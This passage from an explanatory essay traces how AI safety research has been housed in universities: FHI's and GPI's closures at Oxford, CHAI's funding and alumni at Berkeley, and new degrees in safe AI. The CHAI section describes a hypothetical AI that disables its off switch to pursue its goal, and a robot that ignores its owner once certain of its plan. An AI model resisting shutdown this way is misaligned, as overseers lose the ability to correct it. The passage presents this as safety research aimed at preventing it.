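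The remaining senior staff considered several solutions, including having Bostrom direct the research while a chief executive handled the management, or moving FHI into one of Oxford's colleges. They also talked to the Faculty of Physics about a transfer, and some suspected the philosophers of sabotaging it. Leaving the university would have been simplest, but they valued the connection with Oxford.

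Two scandals followed. Many of FHI's staff and supporters belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. The movement's richest new donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in late 2022 and turned out to have defrauded its customers. In January 2023, after learning that a critic had found an email he wrote in 1996, Bostrom published it himself with an apology. In it he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Oxford suspended him and barred him from contact with his colleagues while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and regarded his apology as sincere.

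Bostrom returned to work, but late that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, heard about the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who wanted a computer back.

### What Oxford has said

Oxford has said very little about why it closed FHI. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that "we regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research", and that the decision followed from this. The spokesperson added that FHI had made an important contribution and that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue its work. Ough sent the university detailed questions and received the same statement. In a warmer version given to the student newspaper and quoted in Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, the university called the decision difficult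 and thanked the research team.

Neither version contains a reason or says who decided. Bostrom reports that Oxford told him it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him. The chair of the philosophy faculty declined to talk to Ough. Nearly all the detailed testimony therefore comes from people who worked at FHI, many of whom lost their jobs there or left in frustration. They had no obvious reason to invent criticisms of themselves, so those are more trustworthy than their criticisms of the faculty.

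### Why it closed

The freeze began about two years before FTX collapsed and before the email became public, so neither scandal can have caused it. In an online discussion called *FHI has shut down yesterday*, someone whom Oxford had consulted in a review of FHI's position writes that relations with the faculty and university were already "highly dysfunctional" before the email affair.

The scandals may still have influenced the decision to end the contracts. Bostrom says he asked whether the email had anything to do with the closure and that the university said no. That isn't strong evidence, because Oxford had just cleared him and could hardly have given the same affair as a reason for closing his institute. FHI also had fewer people willing to defend it by then. But it could neither hire nor raise money, so it would probably have closed eventually anyway.

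FHI's staff mostly blamed slow administration. They invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Administrative problems also stopped a Covid-19 forecasting project from expanding. Jan Kulveit had led the project during the first wave and wanted to extend it to warn the whole world about a second. A donor offered the money, but accepting it was too difficult for the university, partly because Kulveit wanted to pay outside software engineers.

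Oxford's rules applied to other centres too, and most of them did not end this way, which counts against this explanation. The rules may have hurt FHI more because it wanted to move faster and do stranger things. From the faculty's point of view, FHI was the source of the extra work. A philosophy faculty doesn't normally need staff who can run a £13.3 million grant and recruit biologists, so a shortage of administrators is a believable reason for the first freeze. It is a less convincing reason for the closure, because by then FHI was much smaller and needed less managing.

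FHI had also made itself unpopular. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior manager there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences described in Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* are small, such as using Gmail instead of the university's email system or travelling without a risk assessment. In another case, FHI bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty had to pay the monthly charges.

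Bostrom seems to have done little to repair relations. He worked mostly at night, disliked interruptions and by all accounts spent little time dealing with the faculty. In his resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom as a thinker but described him as a bad delegator who had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The letter eventually reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but said it set FHI back administratively by about a year.

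Sandberg largely agrees with the criticism in a section of the final report headed "Where we failed". He writes that FHI did not invest enough in university politics to build a lasting relationship with its faculty, misjudged several times how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and kept the informal habits of a small group for too long. This admission is probably the best evidence that FHI contributed to its own closure, because the report otherwise describes the last years as gradual suffocation by the faculty.

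### Different standards of good work

Better manners might not have been enough, because FHI and its faculty disagreed about what good work was. Niel Bowerman, a former FHI assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued highly cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom complained that when a specialist in ancient philosophy retired, the faculty would want to hire another one. Departments normally do this, and on Abbott's account it is why disciplines last. The faculty had students who needed to learn about Aristotle, whereas FHI had no teaching to do and wanted to change its topics whenever something more important came up.

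An academic from another department thought the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for FHI. Some of FHI's own people also had doubts. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar there, thinks much of its research was poor and might even have harmed the understanding of global risks, because it treated AI, pandemics and other dangers separately and neglected the institutions that produce them. Seth Baum, who works on catastrophic risks at another institute, credits Bostrom and FHI with years of serious research behind their public prominence. The people who decided haven't said how much any of this mattered to them.

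In its first two years, when it depended on academic grants and panels, FHI published dozens of journal papers, which suggests that it could meet the faculty's standard when it had to. As philanthropic money came in, FHI became freer to work on AI safety, but it also faced less pressure to publish in the usual academic venues and lost its main reason for doing work that philosophers would recognise. Ough thinks the money also widened the gap between FHI and the faculty.

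Sandberg's report advises anyone who wants to start another FHI to tolerate eccentrics, hold few planning meetings and give little weight to credentials, which shows how far FHI had moved from the way departments work. He also recommends short contracts, because Oxford makes it almost impossible to dismiss anyone and FHI wanted to take chances on unusual people. FHI offered an extension to only about 30% of the people it hired.

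This was a sensible way to find good researchers, but it made the institute very easy to close. The faculty could do so by no longer issuing new contracts, without dismissing a professor of AI safety or abolishing a degree. Sandberg warns imitators not to ignore institutional politics, but one anonymous colleague in the report thinks no organisational template would reproduce FHI, because so much depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture.

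### The Global Priorities Institute

If FHI closed because it fitted badly into a philosophy faculty, an institute in the same faculty that fitted better should have lasted. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was such an institute. It opened in 2018 to study how people can do the most good, and its subjects overlapped with FHI's. In an online discussion of FHI's closure, *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, one commenter called GPI the closest thing to FHI that Oxford had left. Ough describes it as less zany and easier for other academics to recognise.

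GPI's list of publications supports that description. Its philosophers published in journals such as *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Philosophical Quarterly*, including work on AI safety. One paper, in *Philosophical Studies*, was about the shutdown problem, which is how to design a capable AI system that will let people switch it off without trying to prevent or cause the shutdown. A decision theorist can work on that problem and still be doing philosophy. GPI also trained young economists before their doctorates, and its alumni went on to Stanford, MIT, Chicago and other well-known universities. It recruited staff while FHI was frozen, even though the two shared a faculty and offices, so the freeze is unlikely to have been just a general economy measure during the pandemic.

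The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) nevertheless closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years. On its closing page, the institute lists its papers and says it hopes others will continue its research, but gives no reason for the closure.

Lack of money is an obvious possible explanation. According to the University of Oxford's *Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford* (2018), GPI began with gifts from Luke Ding, Shamil Chandaria and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's first grant was £2.41 million over five years, partly to hire three early-career researchers without tenure. The foundation recommended another £2.07 million in February 2023 and £2.4 million more after that, so its support continued well after the FTX collapse. These grants show that GPI still needed gifts to cover its running costs, but not whether more money was available in 2025. Its second director, Vivalt,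 explains in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to do the job.

Another possible cause is the association with effective altruism. The commenter barkbellowroar, in *barkbellowroar's quick takes*, saw GPI's closure as the end of the movement's formal presence in the university and connected the change with FTX. Others in the discussion thought this too strong, and nobody there gave evidence that Oxford had made such a decision. GPI's staff could also have chosen to stop for their own reasons.

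GPI's history is therefore evidence that poor fit isn't a complete explanation. Fitting in better probably helped GPI, since it could hire during the years when FHI couldn't. But it was still a centre with temporary staff and no permanent funding, inside a faculty whose main work was something else. Good relations with a host can help such a centre get its next appointment approved, but they don't oblige the host to keep the centre open if the money runs out or its leaders leave.

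### Where the people and the subject went

Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same philosophy faculty, promising big-picture thinking about how AI could help people flourish. Ough notes that the description sounded much like FHI, but with entirely new staff and much more respect for classical philosophy. The new lab casts some doubt on the explanation that the faculty lacked the capacity to run FHI, although a new lab that follows the rules may need far less attention than an old institute in a dispute. It also shows that a host department can keep a subject but choose different people to work on it. FHI could not prevent this because it had never controlled any posts.

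Some FHI staff stayed at the university for a time. Ord was working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School in 2024, and a few former colleagues joined the school's AI Governance Initiative. By 2025 Ord had moved to Forethought, a nonprofit research group in Oxford that is independent of the university. Sandberg joined a new institute in Stockholm, Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI, and Bostrom told Ough that he'd had enough of academia. Dozens of other former staff work for AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. Leike, for example, led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic.

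FHI gave rise to other organisations long before it closed. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and became its first executive director. AI Impacts, which collects expert forecasts about AI, grew out of a project by Katja Grace, Evans and others at FHI. According to Sandberg, FHI was supposed to work this way, by finding a neglected subject, showing that research on it could make progress, attracting good people and then letting it go. In a note on his website before the closure, Bostrom wrote that FHI had "basically served out its purpose", since many others now supported such research. He may be right, though he wrote this after the faculty had decided not to renew the contracts.

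The Centre for the Governance of AI is the best example in favour of leaving a university. It has done well as an independent organisation that doesn't need a faculty to approve its appointments. Independent institutes can publish research and advise governments as well as university centres can, and usually faster. But they can't award doctorates or create professorships, so each group that leaves to control its own appointments makes AI safety slightly more dependent on other people's departments to train its researchers.

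## The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley: safety research inside computer science

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science there, founded it with colleagues in 2016 and still directs it. He co-wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, which more than 1,300 universities use. Most of the professors who run CHAI already work in computer science departments, so it didn't have to persuade philosophers that it should hire computer scientists, as FHI did.

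### Professors from other departments

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) lists ten faculty members on its *Our People* page. Five teach computer science at Berkeley, three teach it at Cornell or Michigan, and two are psychologists at Princeton. Some entries are years out of date, but all ten hold posts in ordinary departments, and CHAI has no power to replace any of them. Russell holds an endowed chair in engineering, which Berkeley could give to someone in another field, such as circuit design, when he retires.

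CHAI's doctoral students also belong to departments, usually electrical engineering and computer science, which admit them and award their degrees. This makes it easy for a student to change direction. Rohin Shah started a doctorate on program synthesis (getting computers to write programs) and joined CHAI in his fourth year, without leaving his degree, after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important. If AI safety had its own department, he might have had to apply again and start over. A few students took less common routes, such as Thomas Krendl Gilbert, whose doctorate is in "Machine Ethics and Epistemology", but none of the alumni on CHAI's list has a doctorate in AI safety.

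CHAI's own staff consists of an executive director, an assistant director and about a dozen research scientists, engineers and postdoctoral fellows. It invited about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to its tenth annual workshop, a four-day event at a conference centre on the Californian coast in June 2026 (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2026). Frickel and Gross think a new movement needs meeting places of this kind.

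Some of CHAI's support comes through a charity outside the university, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which employs Russell's assistant. Open Philanthropy recommended $705,000 over two years for BERI's work with CHAI, partly to pay machine learning researchers BERI had hired. Open Philanthropy's later grants included $1,126,160 for BERI to spend on a computing cluster and its part-time administrator, and $500,000 for CHAI's interns. A charity can presumably hire an engineer or buy a computer faster than a state university can.

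### The off-switch game

CHAI's researchers also share some objections to the usual approach to AI, which is to give a machine an objective and let it work out how to achieve it. Russell gives his favourite objection in Ford's *Chapter 3. STUART J. RUSSELL*, an interview from a 2018 book. A very capable machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. Russell would instead build machines that try to help people achieve their objectives but are uncertain what those objectives are.

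Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at CHAI, and his advisers formalised this idea in 2017 as the "off-switch game". Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Carrying out the plan immediately is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot proposes the plan and leaves its off switch alone, the owner will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 6 on average (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0).

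More generally, if U is the plan's value to the owner, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. This is never less than the robot can get by acting immediately or switching itself off. But if the robot becomes certain that its plan is good, it gains nothing by waiting and no longer has an incentive to leave the switch alone. The argument also assumes that owners know what they want. If an owner often presses the wrong button, the robot may do better to ignore them.

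"The Off-Switch Game" studies a problem that worried FHI's philosophers, but it is also ordinary AI research. It models the problem as a small game between two players, and Hadfield-Menell and his advisers published it at one of the main AI conferences. A computer science department can award a doctorate for such work without taking a position on whether AI threatens humanity.

### Who paid for CHAI

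CHAI began with a grant of $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy. In *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016), the foundation explains that it wanted to help establish AI safety research as a field. It hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would secure the work's place within machine learning and AI, which suggests that it did not want a separate discipline.

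Russell's reputation was a large part of CHAI's appeal to Open Philanthropy, which knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic more focused on the risks of advanced AI, particularly the risks it cared about most. Outsiders therefore treated Russell, CHAI's director, as an authority on AI safety from the start, but he owed much of that authority to his standing in AI generally.

In 2016 he also had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, $280,000 from DARPA, and $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, spread over ten years. Most of it was already committed, and he didn't plan to announce a centre without a good deal more. He thought CHAI could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy was more cautious, giving even odds that after two years CHAI would be spending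 at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) records the foundation's second large grant, $11,955,246 over five years from January 2021. Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation, which pays for grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. The grant came to about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the yearly rate of the first, and according to Open Philanthropy it was meant to let CHAI do more research and train more students. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019) records a smaller grant between the two, $200,000 for students and postdocs. With the three grants to BERI, the total is just over $20 million, still well short of Russell's $7 million a year.

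### Where the students went

CHAI lists 15 doctoral students among its alumni. Three became professors, at Stanford, MIT and Princeton. Seven work for companies, including two at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. The other five are at nonprofits, some of which CHAI alumni run. Adam Gleave founded FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, and Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety.

These results are good for people who want AI safety research done, but less good for establishing a discipline, because only three of the 15 stayed in academia to train successors. The list doesn't include the other 12's reasons for leaving. Some may have failed to get a university post, but others may never have applied, because AI companies pay far more than universities and have the largest models to work on.

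### A newer centre at Carnegie Mellon

Carnegie Mellon University's *Conceptual Research on Safe AI* introduces a newer centre of that name in Pittsburgh, with funding from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The centre's researchers think AI safety used to consist of two kinds of work. Some people tried to make existing machines safe, for example by keeping early self-driving cars from crashing. Others theorised about systems that didn't exist yet, using abstract ideas such as agents that seek power to achieve their objectives. Chatbots then made experiments on alignment possible. The researchers welcome this, but they worry that a field that studies only today's systems will miss the problems of later ones. They want to do theory again, with the new experimental results in mind.

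The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, an older lab at the same university, shows how such groups fit into departments. It studies how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. Carnegie Mellon University gave the lab's director, Vincent Conitzer, a main post in the Computer Science Department and secondary ones in machine learning, philosophy and business. The lab started with a $3 million gift from the Center for Emerging Risk Research and $500,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which says its grant ran from 2021 to 2025. Conitzer's post does not depend on either source of funding. In its *Announcements*, the foundation advised students who wanted to work at the lab to apply for a doctorate in the Computer Science Department.

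### The bridge argument

Russell argues that safety should remain part of AI. He told Ford that civil engineers don't distinguish between designing bridges and designing bridges that stay up, because not falling down is part of what the word "bridge" means. He wants people to think of AI in the same way and to regard a system nobody can control as bad AI.

Russell went further in a talk six years later (2024, *AI*), calling the phrase "making AI safe" a conceptual trap. It suggests that AI systems arrive like an alien spaceship and that a separate group of people then has to make them harmless, a task he considers hopeless. He thinks developers should instead build systems out of parts they understand and prove that certain disasters can't happen. In his view, this requires AI as a whole to become more like aviation or nuclear power, and having a discipline called AI safety would not be enough.

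He might fear a split like the one in cybersecurity. Companies release software full of security holes, and specialists find some of them and patch the worst after the programmers who made them have moved on to the next product. If AI safety had its own departments, AI researchers might come to think of safety as somebody else's job, and safety researchers would see new systems only after others had made the important design decisions.

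The comparison with bridges is complicated because engineers had to learn to make bridges safe. USENIX's *Learning from other fields*, a set of slides about what computer engineers can learn from bridges, puts the failure rate of iron truss railway bridges in the 1800s at one in four. People already knew what the word "bridge" meant, but that did not keep bridges from falling down. Safety became part of civil engineering because engineers studied the failures, added spare supports so that a bridge could survive losing some of them, and made structures three to six times stronger than their calculated load required. Engineers could also usually learn from a collapse and build the next bridge better, whereas Russell worries that people may not get a second attempt with very capable AI.

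He does argue that companies will have a commercial reason to want safe products. If a household robot cooked the family cat because it had underestimated the cat's sentimental value, nobody would buy household robots again. This is convincing for failures that customers notice early, but less so for a system that behaves well for years and then does something catastrophic, because the company will have made its money by then.

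The cybersecurity example is also weaker evidence than it seems. Dawn Song, a prominent security researcher and CHAI affiliate, is a professor in Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences, as is Russell. Universities have long taught security alongside programming, and software still has vulnerabilities. The more likely reason is that customers rarely pay extra for security and companies are in a hurry. Keeping AI safety inside computer science won't remove that commercial pressure from AI companies.

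Russell objects to a division of labour in which some people build AI and others make it safe, but his argument leaves room for separate institutions. In the same talk he called for an international association for AI safety, which he has since helped to found, and a research institute "of truly global scale". A researcher could share his objection and still want a professorship with "AI safety" in its title.

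### The case for a separate discipline

People who want AI safety to be a separate discipline point to the pressure on young researchers in computer science departments, who need papers that other computer scientists respect before they reach the job market or tenure review. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an online debate, opens with a plea to make AI safety a respected academic field, because universities are how the public tells knowledge from quackery and because publishing forces people to be concrete. One reply objects that this pressure to publish will lead academics to study current systems and to choose small problems they can finish quickly over difficult ones.

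The researchers at Carnegie Mellon's new centre have much the same worry about attention, although they work inside a university and presumably want to publish. A separate discipline could help by having reviewers who value slower work. But those reviewers would still count papers, and papers about experiments on existing models would still be the easiest to write. Psychologists have their own departments and journals, and they still do many small studies.

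Tenure and private money together may protect safety researchers better than a new discipline would. In his 2024 talk, Russell said he had been working for more than a decade on how to define a problem whose solution people would be happy with. He also thought that large language models might be a detour, an opinion few assistant professors could risk holding. This freedom has a drawback, though. Russell admitted that his approach couldn't yet replace ChatGPT, and one of the advances he reported was a helper for the building game Minecraft. Developers have kept building language models, so safety researchers who ignore these models risk having nothing to offer them. The Center for Human-Compatible AI has not ignored language models, and when it asked for posters in 2026, it listed their safety second among its topics, just after "provably beneficial AI".

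The case for separation is harder to rebut when it comes to permanent posts, because nothing obliges Berkeley to replace a safety researcher with another one. Donors could endow a chair in AI safety, but one participant in *The role of academia in AI Safety* suspects that universities would spend the money on their professors' existing work and call it "AI safety" in the press release. He would rather fund a specific professor's project. That would avoid the relabelling but wouldn't create a permanent post in the subject.

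### Who gets hired

The careers of CHAI's alumni suggest that computer science departments do hire safety researchers. The case for separation would be much stronger if they refused. Besides the three doctoral students, two former postdocs became professors, at Oregon State and the University of Southern California. Jacob Steinhardt, a CHAI affiliate who works on how people can oversee very large AI systems, is an associate professor of statistics and computer science at Berkeley. Another affiliate, David Krueger, who openly describes his aim as reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, became an assistant professor at the University of Montreal.

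However, most of the five alumni who became professors could have been hired for work other than safety research. Three of them work on robotics and one on causal inference, fields in which computer science and engineering departments were already hiring. Hadfield-Menell, at MIT, is the clearest example of someone who became known for alignment research. As with the professors in Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore's data, doing familiar research seems to have helped them get hired. Five people are too few to be sure of this, and the list can't include anyone who was turned down because their work looked too strange.

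CHAI has to find its members among the people Berkeley's departments choose to hire. Its two newest faculty members appear to be Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, Berkeley assistant professors of computer science who mainly study health, inequality and human behaviour. They are valuable colleagues for a centre interested in what people want from AI, but neither has a post in AI safety.

Universities do advertise jobs in AI safety by name, but often for a year or two. Carnegie Mellon is a useful example because several of its departments were recruiting at about the same time:

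- Carnegie Mellon University's *Post Doctoral Fellow (vc-llm)* (2025) was for research on making language models safe and reliable, in the Computer Science Department.
- Carnegie Mellon University's *Postdoctoral Research Opportunity on AI Safety* offered two years in the college of public policy and information systems, with applications due in November 2025.
- Carnegie Mellon University's *Postdoctoral Fellow* offered one year from about summer 2026, in the college of humanities and social sciences, working partly with Gleave's FAR.AI.

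All three are temporary posts. The college offering the second says its fellowships are meant to encourage people to pursue academic careers, but they don't come with a professorship in AI safety at the end. These advertisements don't show what departments elsewhere are doing, and they may understate the demand for safety researchers, because departments often advertise professorships in computer science without naming a specialty and can hire a safety researcher that way. This is good for the person they hire, but it doesn't create a permanent post in AI safety.

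### Dependence on a few donors

Coefficient Giving has allocated more than $4 billion since 2014, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). Only part of this was for AI, since the foundation also gives heavily to causes such as global health. Its staff choose subjects they consider important and neglected, look for researchers, and recommend grants. A professor with a suitable project can therefore get money without convincing a panel of other computer scientists, which greatly helps unusual research.

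Few university grants are as large or as long as CHAI's. Poupart, at Waterloo, and Ganapathi, at Carleton University, received $412,500 over two years for work on safer AI agents. Longterm Wiki's *University of Texas at Austin — AI Safety Research* records $885,000 over two years, from December 2024, for research and field-building under Christian Tarsney and Brad Knox. Computing alone can cost more than either grant. Open Philanthropy notes that Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley received $2,587,634 for computing over three years, which is more per year than the Texas project's annual funding.

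Most of CHAI's doctoral students took four to seven years to finish, so a professor who admits a student on a two-year grant has to find the rest of the money elsewhere. A two-year grant fits a postdoc's contract much better. Such grants therefore make it easier to create jobs like the one Carnegie Mellon advertised than to train new PhDs, and they can't pay for a professor's whole career.

Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, funds projects and also gives fellowships to individual researchers, including Pierson, through its AI2050 programme. A fellowship can free an academic to spend more time on AI safety, but the university has usually already created their post in another subject.

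Government money could make the field less dependent on private donors. In 2016 Russell also applied to the National Science Foundation for between $7 million and $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy didn't wait for the decision, because it was months away and competition was fierce. It knew of no other donor likely to give CHAI substantial money soon. Computer science had once depended almost as heavily on DARPA, but universities already paid its professors.

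CHAI's second large grant covered the five years ending around the start of 2026. If Coefficient Giving turned to other causes, CHAI would lose much less than FHI did when its faculty stopped renewing contracts. CHAI's professors would keep their jobs, and most students could probably finish their degrees by teaching or joining another project. The postdocs and engineers would have to leave when their contracts ran out. Groups at Carnegie Mellon, Waterloo and Texas would be seeking new money from the same few donors at the same time. Many of the professors could go back to robotics or causal inference, where other grants are available, and their departments would have no reason to object.

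## Degrees and doctoral programmes in AI safety

Students at the Center for Human-Compatible AI take their doctorates in computer science and other established subjects. A few universities have started degrees with "safe" or "safety" in the title. The staff who run these degrees have to decide what everybody in the field ought to know, a question researchers can leave open for years. Computer scientists had a model curriculum by 1968, and it helped their departments hire one another's graduates.

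### Two British doctorates

Two British Centres for Doctoral Training (CDTs) train PhD students in safe AI. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, pays universities to run CDTs, each of which trains yearly groups of PhD students on one theme. York's centre, SAINTS, took its first students in September 2024. It aims to recruit about 12 students a year and 60 in all, according to the University of York's *SAINTS CDT*.

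SAINTS grew out of safety engineering, the discipline that tries to keep aircraft, railways and medical equipment from hurting people. Its director, Ibrahim Habli, argues in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral training centre for next generation of safe AI experts* that Britain has a head start on safe AI because engineers already have methods for managing safety. One of these is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and place.

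AI makes safety cases harder to write because the system may keep changing once it is in use. York's proposal, in a collection of summaries from UKRI (2023), gives the example of a cancer-screening service that has to adapt to regional differences in how clinics treat patients. Each time the developers retrain it, some of the evidence in the safety case stops applying, and somebody has to work out which tests to repeat. SAINTS students study how to keep safety cases up to date and how people can oversee machines that make more and more decisions on their own.

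King's College London started the other programme with Imperial College London in about 2019. Its theme, according to the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *PhD programme*, is symbolic AI, in which a system works with explicit statements and rules. If a warehouse robot follows such rules, a program can in principle check every situation they allow and prove that the robot never enters an aisle while a person is in it. But the proof is about a model of the warehouse, so it won't help if the robot's camera fails to notice the person. Such proofs are also much harder to get for language models, which work with billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Some students have moved beyond symbolic AI, including Israel Mason-Williams, who has worked with Microsoft Research on how large AI models differ in their behaviour.

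The University of York described its PhD in Safe AI as Britain's first and only multidisciplinary PhD devoted solely to the safety of AI (*Applications now open for PhD in Safe AI*, 2023). The programme takes people from computer science, engineering, mathematics, health sciences, law, philosophy and sociology, and sends those who can't program to a boot camp before term starts. Students spend much of their first six months on taught courses and teamwork, and later write an 80,000-word thesis.

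Every student at York has a "primary discipline" and can use the facilities of that department. The university hopes they will become "future leaders within their discipline", evidently meaning law or engineering rather than safe AI. This is sensible, because graduates can apply for academic jobs at many law schools but there are hardly any departments of safe AI. York has therefore created a doctorate in safe AI without expecting the subject to provide its graduates with academic careers. Students in the London programme register at King's or Imperial, depending on where their main supervisor works.

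Neither centre has permanent funding. York's covers five yearly intakes. King's and Imperial welcomed their fifth cohort in about 2023, according to the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *Training the next generation of experts*, and in the same year a team at King's applied for a new centre in "Safe, Trusted and Responsible" AI. Their proposal was one of 32 that UKRI invited to the second round. Other applicants proposed centres in "Trustworthy Responsible" AI, "Human-centric Responsible" AI and "Dependable and Deployable" AI for robots. Applicants clearly expected UKRI to fund research on making AI behave well, but they hadn't agreed on a name for it. That makes a job market harder to start, because a department seeking graduates in the subject wouldn't know which title to ask for.

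The British government has recently made the York doctorate easier to afford. The basic stipend rose from £19,237 a year to £20,780, according to the University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)*. For 2026–27, WeAreDevelopers' *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence* advertises £31,000, tax-free, for students who qualify for home fees. International students don't get the increase. It comes from a £48.4 million scheme for 500 doctoral students, which the University of Edinburgh's *TechExpert* (2025) describes as a way to develop skills for jobs in AI. The government's list of eligible programmes, *TechExpert*, has about 40 entries, including quantum computing, semiconductors and plant biology. AI safety students are therefore getting more money mainly because ministers want more people with technical doctorates.

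### Master's degrees in Florida and Dortmund

The University of Florida wants to offer a two-year master's degree in AI Safety, which it says will be the first interdisciplinary one. The university's *Education* sets out three graduate certificates of three courses each, covering the ethics of new technologies, the technical and philosophical foundations of AI safety, and the governance of AI within organisations, countries and the world. Students would finish with a project for a company.

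The University of Florida does not appear to have enrolled anyone in its AI Safety degree yet, since it still describes the degree as in development. In May 2026 it celebrated 24 graduates of a new AI master's, but that degree was in AI Systems. According to the university's *Engineering celebrates first graduates in new AI and data science masters programs* (2026), the AI Systems degree combines computer science, mathematics, engineering and ethics, and was introduced while employers' demand for AI skills was soaring. An AI Safety degree will have to compete for some of the same students, who may wonder which title employers prefer.

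In Germany, TU Dortmund's computer science department offers a four-semester master's in Safe Artificial Intelligence, taught in English. According to TU Dortmund's *Safe Artificial Intelligence*, the degree aims to help people understand and control intelligent systems and to develop systems with mathematical guarantees. Applicants need a good bachelor's degree in computer science, mathematics, computer engineering, physics or statistics, so a degree in philosophy or law, which York would welcome, does not qualify. Applicants must also submit a scientific essay on safe intelligent systems.

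Russell wants safety to be part of computer science and taught by computer scientists, and Dortmund's degree comes close to that. It is probably also at less risk of closing than Florida's, because a department can share lecturers between the degree and its other courses, and can keep it going with few students. Florida's degree needs people from several subjects to keep cooperating.

Both are only master's degrees, though, and universities have awarded plenty of those in bioethics without creating many departments for it.

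### Short courses and the doctorate

The most ambitious plan for a new discipline comes from a 150-hour course in AI evaluation, the testing of what AI systems can do and how they are likely to behave. The course ran online from February 2026 and ended with a week in Valencia in May. Mason-Williams (2026), in *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation*, reports that the organisers chose 40 people from more than 600 applicants and that Coefficient Giving paid for everything. Graduates received a diploma worth a quarter of a year's university credits from ValgrAI, a graduate school and research network in Valencia.

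Mason-Williams says the programme is meant to relieve a shortage of evaluators at AI companies and government safety institutes, and to make AI evaluation an academic discipline in its own right. The organisers say in their announcement, *International Programme on AI Evaluations*, that they intend to turn the pilot into a full master's degree in the following academic year. They accept that people can do great work without an academic background, but think a university qualification would help evaluators influence important decisions.

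AI evaluation may benefit from being a much smaller subject than AI safety. Its practitioners can say fairly exactly what they do. Their claim rests on an activity, so by Nnona's argument it should survive changes in AI systems better than a claim based on language models would. Regulators may also come to need these practitioners. In mid-2026 the European Commission invited experts to discuss what qualifications outside evaluators of the most powerful general-purpose models should have. José Hernández-Orallo, whom the Universitat Politècnica de València calls the driving force behind the course, also sits on a scientific committee that advises the Commission's AI Office.

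If the Commission required evaluators to hold a recognised qualification, the Valencia course could be the start of a profession. But the Commission may well not require one. It selected participants for its discussion by their experience of evaluating models, and it could decide that experience is enough for evaluators too, just as lawyers and philosophers could advise on bioethics without a degree in it.

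The course also competes with training that does not lead to a qualification. Its organisers list bootcamps such as ARENA, online courses such as BlueDot Impact's, and mentored research programmes such as MATS, where participants spend roughly three months on a project under an established researcher. The Future of Life Institute, one of Russell's early funders, supports a slower route into the field through PhD fellowships, which pay tuition and living costs for students who want to prevent AI from causing human extinction. These students still take their degrees in existing departments.

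For someone who wants to work at an AI company or a research nonprofit, a mentored project of a few months may well be more useful than a doctorate. York's first doctoral students will finish in about 2028, four years after they started, and the AI systems they read about when they applied will be long out of date by then. York itself tells applicants that many AI careers don't require a PhD. An employer who knows the mentor can learn a lot about a candidate from a three-month project, and the candidate can start work while a doctoral student is still taking courses.

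The argument for a doctorate is that some problems take longer than three months, and that a beginner who has only worked on a mentor's idea may not know how to find a good idea alone. A doctoral student also has time to discover that an approach doesn't work. The argument is more persuasive for theory than for testing the newest model, because a test result can lose most of its value within a year.

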